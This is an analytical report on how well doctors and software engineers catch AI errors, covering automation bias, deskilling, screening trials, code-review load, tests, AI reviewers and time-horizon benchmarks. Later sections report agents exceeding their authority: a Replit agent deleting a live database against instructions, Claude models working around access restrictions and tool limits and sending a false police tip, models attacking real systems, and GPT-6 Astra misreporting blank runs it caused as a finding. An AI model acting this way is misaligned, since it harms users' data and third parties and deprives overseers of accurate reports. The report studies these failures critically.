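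Telling doctors that a system is unreliable does little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice despite such a warning. A signal about the particular case seems more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 AI-trained doctors, again with errors in three of six recommendations. One group learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and saw a coloured traffic light beside each recommendation, along with an accuracy rating averaged from three AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

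The traffic light depends on the other models detecting the error. If they all make the same error, the light will be green and the doctor may trust the wrong answer even more. The trial tested the light and the general accuracy figure together, so either might have produced the benefit.

Explanations have a poor record of helping doctors catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing what the AI had relied on did not remove the harm. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made doctors agree more with the suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

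Cited sources had a similar effect in the dermatology study, even though doctors can check them. When CORA was right and the doctor wrong, doctors adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it and 34% if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the doctor right, doctors gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a citation supported CORA's answer and in 2 of 25 where they did not. The numbers are small, and the doctors rated the citations themselves, so some may have found a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. The result still matters for the American exemption for decision support, which relies on doctors being able to review the basis of a recommendation, because a real guideline that seems to fit a wrong answer can make the error harder to catch.

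Checking also gets worse when it takes more effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify independently. *Automation bias: a systematic review* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) had already identified workload and time pressure as likely causes of automation bias. Much of the recent evidence comes from studies that gave doctors a few written cases and more than ten minutes for each, so it may overstate how well doctors catch AI errors on a crowded ward.

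How rarely a problem occurs may affect how often doctors miss it as much as haste does. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a screening practice, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in those images. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

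Doctors looking for rare AI errors could well behave the same way. In the opening example, suppose the catch rate fell from 60% to 30% as the AI improved from 10% errors to 2%. The final error rate would then be 4.3% instead of 3.7%. But a doctor who expects few errors will probably also override fewer correct answers. If *f* fell to 0.5%, the final rate would be 1.9%, barely better than the AI's 2% alone, and review would still take the doctor's time.

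Experiments in which 30% or 50% of the advice is wrong cannot show which of these will happen. They may overestimate how often doctors would catch a good system's errors, because doctors who see an error every few minutes have reason to stay alert.

### Loss of skill

Doctors may also become worse at the task itself after using AI for a while. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

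The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall of a fifth in three months. Critics pointed to workload, since the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have grown used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively when it was off, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a lost skill. A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for some months and then testing both groups without it.

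Agweyu and colleagues raise the same concern about clinical officers in Kenya and call for research into designs that encourage clinicians to keep reasoning for themselves. If skill does decline, doctors will catch fewer AI errors, and warnings about automation bias will not solve the problem. Warnings can make doctors more sceptical of the AI, but a doctor who no longer recognises an abnormality has no independent answer to compare with the AI's. The decline would be hard to see in everyday results while the AI worked well, and would show up when the software failed or met an unfamiliar case.

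### How the Swedish screening trial divided the work

The Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening is the strongest evidence that radiologists and AI can do better together than radiologists alone. A commercial AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two, the usual number, read those that scored 10.

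*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, after screening has failed to detect them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 without it. News reports presented this as a 12% reduction, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to show that AI support was not substantially worse, and it succeeded. The higher detection rate with AI support is better established. It did not come from calling back more healthy women, because specificity (the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears) was 98.5% in both groups.

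The arrangement avoided some of the weaknesses of ordinary review. A radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI's scores were used to choose where a second radiologist would be most useful. A low score might have made the single reader less careful, but the results already include any cancers missed for that reason.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) notes that the trial used one type of mammography machine and that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read each examination. They also do not show that the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone.

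*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined a different division of labour, with AI as the first of two readers, and the result was worse. The second reader, a radiologist, was more likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI than one from a human colleague, with about twice the odds of reaching the right decision. But final accuracy was lower with AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI's threshold was badly chosen and it flagged too many healthy women for the radiologists' corrections to make up for.

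### Designing the review

A hospital can apply the same principle as MASAI by giving more attention to the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and the doctor, as in the earlier example, catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of correct answers. If the AI marks 200 cases as doubtful and 15 of the errors are among them, its error rate in that group is 7.5%, above the break-even rate. Reviewing only those 200 cases would leave about 17 errors in all, compared with 20 without review and 37 if the doctor reviewed everything. If the AI's marks were unrelated to its errors, so that the 20 errors were spread evenly, reviewing 200 cases would raise the total to about 23.

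Another option is to make overrides harder. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* recorded 86 cases where at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. Hospitals can't have five people read each X-ray, but they could ask for a second opinion only when the first doctor wants to overrule the AI. If this reduced wrong overrides from 3% to 1% and the catch rate from 60% to 50%, the break-even rate would fall from 4.8% to about 2%. However, a doctor short of time may accept a doubtful answer to avoid finding a colleague.

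The right rule also depends on the reviewer's experience. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, consultants were right in 45% of their disagreements with the AI and junior residents in 33%. Juniors would benefit more from a second opinion, but they also need to practise reading mammograms without AI if they are to become consultants who can catch its errors.

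A hospital needs its own values for *c* and *f* to set any of these rules sensibly. To measure a catch rate (*c*) of about 60% to within ten percentage points, it would need to plant roughly 90 wrong AI outputs in its doctors' ordinary work, with a safeguard to stop them from affecting patients' treatment. To measure a wrong-override rate (*f*) of about 3% to within one percentage point, it would need about 1,100 cases in which the AI was right. A busy radiology department sees that many cases in a few weeks, but it may have to follow the patients for a year or more to learn which answers were correct.

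## How well engineers catch errors in AI-written code

A software team can often run its code and find out in minutes whether it works, while a radiology department may wait a year or more to learn which of its readings were correct. The team can also take precautions that doctors lack for most decisions about a patient: repeating the same tests after every change, giving a new version to a few customers first, and returning to the old version if something breaks.

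These advantages have limits. Restoring the old code does not take back a wrong payslip or an email that has already been sent, and it may not recover deleted records. An engineer may also have to review thousands of lines at once, some of which affect parts of the product that the change does not edit.

### Fifty hours of review

A team that reviews 200 code changes a week at 15 minutes each spends 50 hours on review. If coding agents raise the number to 600, the same 50 hours allow 5 minutes each. Keeping to 15 minutes would take another 100 hours a week, or two and a half more full-time reviewers.

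SmartBear, which makes review software, advises engineers to review no more than about 500 lines of code an hour. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that the median change was 63 lines for OpenAI's Codex agent and 495 for Claude Code. At 500 lines an hour, an engineer would need about 8 minutes to review the median Codex change and about an hour for the median Claude Code change.

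Agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 merged changes a week that contain no human-written code, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes would occupy eight people full-time. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub by June 2026. Ladybird, a web browser project, now accepts code only from its own maintainers.

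Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) used records from the systems of 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two of highest. Median review time rose about fivefold between the two periods, and teams merged 31% more changes without any review. A change can spend most of its time in review waiting for somebody to open it, so the longer time does not show that engineers read more carefully. Faros AI sells tools for measuring engineering work, and other things that changed at these companies over the same two years could have affected the figures.

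### What developers report

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. Many prepared carefully, for example by agreeing a plan with the agent, splitting the task into small parts or listing files that it must never delete. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, some read every line, while others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or judged the agent's plan instead of its code. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said the lines "looked legit". An agent told to fix one fault might alter other parts of the code, so the developer had to read the whole change again.

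Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners and surveyed 50 graduates of their institution for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*. One interviewee estimated that reviewing an agent's work took three to four times as long as generating it. Another described some AI-written code as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". The interviewees' teams had begun to write more detailed specifications and to turn recurring rules into automatic checks that block changes that break them. Five interviews are too few to show how common these practices are.

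A larger survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), questioned 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Of these, 78% reported having more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. They also said they were stricter with AI. If a change reorganised code without altering what it did and had passed its automated tests, 52% would probably accept it without further explanation if a human wrote it, compared with 20% if an AI did. The questionnaire probably exaggerates this gap, because the AI question always came second and asked specifically about extra human explanation.

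*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) found no such strictness in an experiment with 447 Microsoft engineers. The engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly varied labels describing the author. A statement that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or the author, whereas a senior job title improved both. The AI label described a person who used AI as a tool, so engineers might treat a change written entirely by an agent differently.

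### How closely reviewers look

Some of the Microsoft engineers left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, until the researchers required at least one. Butler and colleagues did not report what share of the bugs participants found, and none of the other studies here measured what share of errors engineers catch when reading AI-written code. The nearest figures come from Steve McConnell's 2004 handbook *Code Complete*, which estimates that informal code reviews find 20% to 35% of defects and formal inspections 45% to 70%. Those figures are for code written by people, who could explain their choices to reviewers.

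The evidence on how much attention reviewers give is better. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, counted human review comments in leading open-source AI projects. In data up to June 2026, code output rose while comments per line fell, and the rate was far lower for automated accounts. The decline is consistent with reviewers spreading their attention over more code, though cleaner code would also attract fewer comments.

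Other AI systems now do much of the visible reviewing of AI-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agent-written changes that received a review, 58% were reviewed only by AI agents and 8% only by humans. For human-written changes in the same projects, the human-only share was 25%. About a quarter of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent.

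Some engineers at AI companies admit that they have mostly stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If nobody can explain a piece, its development should stop. They expect the prospect of an audit to improve checking, and cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. That supports holding engineers accountable, but engineers who feel accountable would still have no more than 5 minutes for each change.

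### Defects in merged code

In the Faros AI data, bugs per developer rose by 54% as teams moved from low to high AI use. Each developer also merged 16% more changes, and the average change was 51% larger. Together, these figures imply about a third more bugs per change but about an eighth fewer per line. This estimate is rough because the figures are averages across different teams, but it suggests that AI-assisted code may be no worse line by line, even though customers encounter more bugs.

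Studies of public projects can compare agents with people more directly. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for repairs to faults in merged changes within 30 days. Kraishan looked for reversals within 90 days and for "security smells", patterns that often indicate a weakness, such as a password written into the code. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared how often projects accepted changes.

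| Measure | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed a verified fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
| Reversed within 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% | Kraishan |
| Contained a security smell | 2.9% | 4.6% | Kraishan |
| Accepted by the project | 76.8% | 82.8% | *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* |

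Agents' changes needed repair more often than people's, but only by little more than one change in a hundred. Codex's changes were reversed about half as often as people's, and Devin's were reversed more often, so a single figure for AI code would hide differences between products. Kraishan identified reversals from the descriptions of later edits to the same file, and some of those edits may have undone other work. People may also give agents the easier tasks. The changes in the first three rows date from December 2024 to July 2025, and today's agents are much more capable.

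A rejected change is not necessarily faulty. Peralta and colleagues, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that only 36% of rejected agent changes reflected a clear failure by the agent.

Laboratory results on security look much worse. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test that 45% of AI-written samples failed. But those samples came straight from a model, whereas Kraishan examined changes submitted to real projects, many of which would have had little to do with security. Kraishan's method also would have missed flaws that depend on how several parts of a program interact, because it searched for suspicious patterns.

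The figures for bugs, repairs and reversals include only errors that somebody noticed. If the underpaid workers in the payroll case took three months to complain, the change that caused the error would count as a success in a 30-day study.

### Replit's deleted database

Reviewing code does not protect against an agent that can act directly on a live system. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a service that creates software from users' descriptions. The agent could edit the code and run commands on the application's live database. Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that erased records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

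The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and no software enforced it. Replit lacked the ordinary safeguards of giving the agent a separate copy of the database for development work and requiring a person to approve destructive commands. The command took effect at once, so no one could review the change first.

Lemkin restored the data with Replit's rollback function, although the agent had written that it could not be recovered. Dhanorkar and colleagues list Replit's database erasures among irreversible errors, but this one could be reversed because there was a backup.

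Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the failure "unacceptable", offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, and Masad said it was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. The public account comes mainly from posts by Lemkin and Masad, which agree on the central facts. Replit was held accountable without a court or licensing board, partly because Lemkin had a large audience, which most customers do not have.

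### Tests and proofs

Automated tests are the most common substitute for reading code. They can be repeated with little effort and without fatigue, but they check only the cases that somebody thought to include. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that a stricter set of tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 agent-written solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real programming tasks.

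Stricter tests do not settle what the code should do. Shen and colleagues examined 55 faulty solutions that had passed the original tests, and judged that in 32 of them the written request might not require the behaviour that the stricter test checked. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues suggested that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests covered everything the designer wanted. Someone at the payroll company would still have had to remember the union agreement in order to test for it.

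Formal proof goes further by showing mathematically that code meets a written specification for every possible input. Such proofs have taken a lot of work. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reported about 11 person-years of proof work for an operating-system core of 8,700 lines. AI should reduce that work considerably. But a proof holds only if its assumptions about everything outside the proved code are true. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three such systems, mostly at the interface between proved and unproved code.

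The specification can also be wrong. An agent could produce a valid proof that the payroll software rounds every shift to the nearest quarter-hour, as specified, and the two customers' workers would still be underpaid.

### A second AI as reviewer

AI reviewers find many real bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on code changes that had introduced bugs, which people later confirmed and fixed. On 1,000 tasks from open-source projects, the best AI reviewer identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for the best model five months earlier. The best reviewer caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the change, so it could have improved the original review. Results were up to 25.5% worse on a company's private code, where finding the bugs more often required knowledge of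 the wider project.

False alarms take up engineers' time, but this test did not measure them. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) studied twelve models reviewing code for computer chips. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

AI reviewers did much worse on faulty code that had already passed its tests. Shen and colleagues gave three Claude 5.5 models the 55 faulty solutions and 35 correct ones, at three levels of effort. The best combination of model and effort still accepted 45% of the faulty solutions. Across all nine combinations, the reviewers accepted 59% of the faulty solutions and rejected 9% of the correct ones. If one change in six were faulty, a reviewer with those average rates would reduce the proportion of faulty code among accepted changes to about one in nine. Reviews by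 the largest model cost about nine cents each, so this modest improvement may be worth the price. The 32 disputed cases may make the reviewers look worse than they are, and two of the three researchers are connected to a company that makes a review tool.

An AI reviewer from a different company is not fully independent of the AI that wrote the code. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common.

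The writer and the reviewer can also share a mistake because they work from the same incomplete information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted single bugs in short pieces of code. Claude caught every textbook error in every attempt. When the errors depended on knowledge of a particular field and Claude had no specification to consult, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. In one case, Claude raised a different concern in all five reviews and declared the faulty code correct. An AI reviewer at the payroll company would have read the same request as the agent and found that the code fulfilled it.

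AI comments may not help human reviewers find the most serious bugs. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems, but did not find more of the serious ones or save any time.

### Permissions and staged release

Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do directly. A company can keep the agent in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) and withhold the passwords for live data. Unlike an instruction in a conversation, these limits hold whatever the agent tries. But they do not stop an engineer from merging incorrect code, as happened at the payroll company, and a list of forbidden actions covers only those that somebody anticipated.

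Staged release reduces the number of people an error affects, as long as the error appears in the first group. Suppose the payroll company has 400 customers and gives the new version to 20 of them, chosen at random. The group has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of the two customers with the union agreement. Even if it does, the company might not learn of the error until the affected workers check their payslips at the end of the month.

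The company could instead run both the old and new versions on last month's hours and compare the payslips, without paying anyone. This would cover all 400 customers and show every payslip that changed. But the new rounding rule was supposed to change payslips, so the mistaken changes would look much like the intended ones.

Since no substitute covers everything, O'Reilly, a technical publisher, recommends fully reading code that controls access, moves money or can destroy data, and inspecting only the design of other changes. A team with 50 hours to review 600 changes a week could spend 30 minutes on each of the 60 most critical, leaving just over 2 minutes for each of the rest. Someone has to sort the changes correctly, because a dangerous one in the wrong group would get almost no attention. The payroll change would get the full 30 minutes because it affects pay, but that would help only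 if the reviewer knew about the union agreement or asked somebody who did.

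## What general competence would require

The payroll agent wrote correct code for the request it received, so no test of programming skill would have predicted the 6,000 wrong payslips. General competence is broader than programming skill, and an organisation could test for it by gathering evidence on five requirements.

| Requirement | Evidence for a scan-reading tool | Evidence for a coding agent |
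|---|---|---|
| Accuracy across the whole job | results for every kind of finding in an unselected run of scans that radiologists also read | the share of a team's ordinary tasks that its senior engineers would accept without changes |
| Performance on unfamiliar cases | results from hospitals, scanners and rare diseases absent from its training | results on private code with unwritten rules |
| Recognising when to stop or ask | a much lower error rate in the scans it reports than in those it passes to a doctor | questions about requests that leave out something important |
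| Staying within authorised actions | no access to other patients' records, even when they would help | no way around a block, even when the block prevents it from finishing |
| Stability when the system or its setting changes | the same results after a software update or a new scanner | the same results after a new model version or a change in the code around it |

A system needs all five, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. A hospital would dismiss a radiologist who read scans very well but looked through strangers' records. Few organisations have measured their own staff on these qualities, so they would often have to test people alongside the software.

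### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The best-known measure of AI's ability in software is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, then works out the task length, in human time, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

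A model with that horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours. It is more reliable on shorter tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the curve that relates success to length. In simplified form, the chance *p* of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one-fifth as long as its 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio METR found in its original 2025 paper. The formula then gives these lengths for a 27-hour horizon:

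| Chance of success | Length of task in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 95% | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The bottom row is the least certain. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape at that end. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in which, for tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, length had almost no bearing on how hard the task was for AI. The true figure could therefore be well above or below 8 minutes. Even so, the 27-hour figure offers little reassurance to a payroll company that wants 99 changes in 100 to be right.

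The 27-hour estimate is also uncertain, because it depends on how quickly a small number of people finished each task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in those timings as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, the true horizon could be as low as about 12 hours or as high as about 62. The speed of improvement is better established, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

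People fail long tasks as well. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks, but those people were new to each project. Engineers who had worked on a company's payroll software for years would be faster on it and would know things the task description left out.

### An employer's standard

The research institute Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, using the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. An employer who chose between them by benchmark score would have missed a large difference in the quality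 of their work.

A score of 82% does not mean that 82% of the work is ready to use. The best models scored 65% in an earlier round, but according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. One model was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

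METR's newer tests of judgment gave similar results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best designs improved in a year from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it.

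OpenAI's internal records show that its AI agents' success varied widely by task. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal records with METR-style estimates of time horizons, meaning how long a task, measured by the time a person needs, AI can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

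METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, while an employer's tasks depend on conversations, habits and taste. This difference is a better explanation for the gap than Naam's, which treats the gap as a reason to distrust the benchmarks. Developers also train models most heavily where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to other work. A software engineer does both kinds of task, so neither the 27 hours nor Epoch's failing grades describe the whole job. Epoch's tasks also come from one small research organisation, and a company with lower standards would have accepted more of the work.

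### From written cases to live patients

Medical evidence has a similar gap, between written cases and live care. AI looks strongest on written cases. In the study by Wu and colleagues, for example, leading models working alone outscored doctors. But whoever writes a case has already talked to the patient, decided which facts matter and left out most of the rest.

Tests that use real patients' records remove some of that help. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced doctors on the records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital. With only the information available when patients arrived, o1 named the right or nearly the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of cases, and the doctors did so in about half. The model still relied on notes that nurses and doctors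 had written after seeing the patient.

Results can get much worse when a model has to get the facts from an ordinary person. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of an illness and asked them what to do. Models that read the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who described the problem to the same models in their own words named one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without AI. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not recognise the right suggestion when they received it. Newer models may ask better questions than the older ones in this study, but testing those older models with a medical exam would not have revealed the weakness.

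Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested AI with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). Google's AMIE system interviewed 100 people by text before their primary care appointments, while a doctor watched each conversation and could stop it, though none had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases. Reviewers who did not know the source rated its diagnoses and the doctors' about equally, but the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

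This is encouraging evidence for one part of a doctor's job. But a study of 100 patients is too small to reveal rare dangerous mistakes, and AMIE did not examine anyone, order a test or follow a patient for months. In the much larger trial at Penda Health in Kenya, where AI advised clinicians, better notes did not lead to clearly better outcomes for patients. As of late 2026, AI reasons about a well-described case at least as well as many doctors, but there is little evidence that it can run a consultation and hardly any that it can do the rest of the work.

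### Unfamiliar cases and missing facts

A model can do well on a test because the questions resemble those in its training data. To check for this, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the right answer in 68 multiple-choice medical questions with "none of the other answers" (*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025). A doctor who understood the medicine should still choose correctly. The six models' scores fell by 9 to 38 percentage points. The two models that reasoned at length before answering lost the least. Nearly all later models reason this way, so their scores would probably fall less.

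The newest models can also solve problems that are new to everyone. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Open problems in physics are extremely difficult, but their statements usually contain the information a solver needs. The description of the payroll overtime change, an easy task, left out the one fact that mattered. Practitioners face this kind of gap far more often, as when a patient does not mention a herbal remedy or a customer has an arrangement that nobody wrote down. Success at research problems is therefore weak evidence that a system will handle an odd case in everyday work.

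A new hospital can be unfamiliar to a model in the same way. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all admitted patients. However, it is much simpler than today's models.

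### Knowing when to stop or ask

Most tests discourage a model from admitting that it does not know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. It proposes telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by answering, so it does better to abstain. A hospital could score its tools this way and set the threshold according to how much harm an error would do.

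Software can learn which cases to leave to a doctor. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, trained a system to choose, for each mammogram, between an AI's opinion and a doctor's. On past British screening data, compared with the usual two readers, it cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers and reduced the doctors' workload by 66%. The system had a narrow choice to make and thousands of past cases with known outcomes to learn from, advantages that an agent working for hours on an unusual task lacks.

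Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment from Epoch's tests in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the blanks as a key finding about those models, although it had caused them. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A system with that preference is a poor judge of when to ask for help, even if it is otherwise capable.

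### Agents that exceed their authority

A system can finish a task well and still do something nobody allowed it to do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports four kinds of such behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
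- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of the tool it had for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. *Fortune* reported one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two months it took to detect and report this "unacceptable".

Anthropic says that these cases had minimal real-world impact, but that is little evidence that the models kept to their limits. In most of the cases, a model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. A human employee who reached paid data without paying would be in trouble even if nobody lost much money. Greater ability makes the problem harder because a more capable agent can find more ways past a block. Ordinary tests may miss this behaviour if they check only whether the agent finished the task.

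Anthropic had earlier disclosed four more serious incidents, in which models attacked real outside systems during security tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, even though the models had been given false information, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

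A useful incident rate would measure how often models exceed their authority when they have both the means and a reason to do so. The figure of four incidents in 481 million transcripts doesn't measure this, because most of those transcripts gave a model no opportunity to attack anything. OpenAI ran a test that comes closer to measuring it for GPT-6 Astra, using computer tasks chosen to provoke misconduct, and found that the model caused fewer bad outcomes than the other leading models. That result compares AI systems with each other, but a company deciding what to let an agent do also needs to know how a trusted employee would have behaved with the same tasks and access.

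### When the system or its setting changes

Updating a model can change its behavior in ways users do not expect. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The share of its answers to programming questions that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the newer version put extra formatting marks around the code. The newer version was not necessarily worse at programming, but any company whose systems fed those answers straight into another program would suddenly have had a serious fault.

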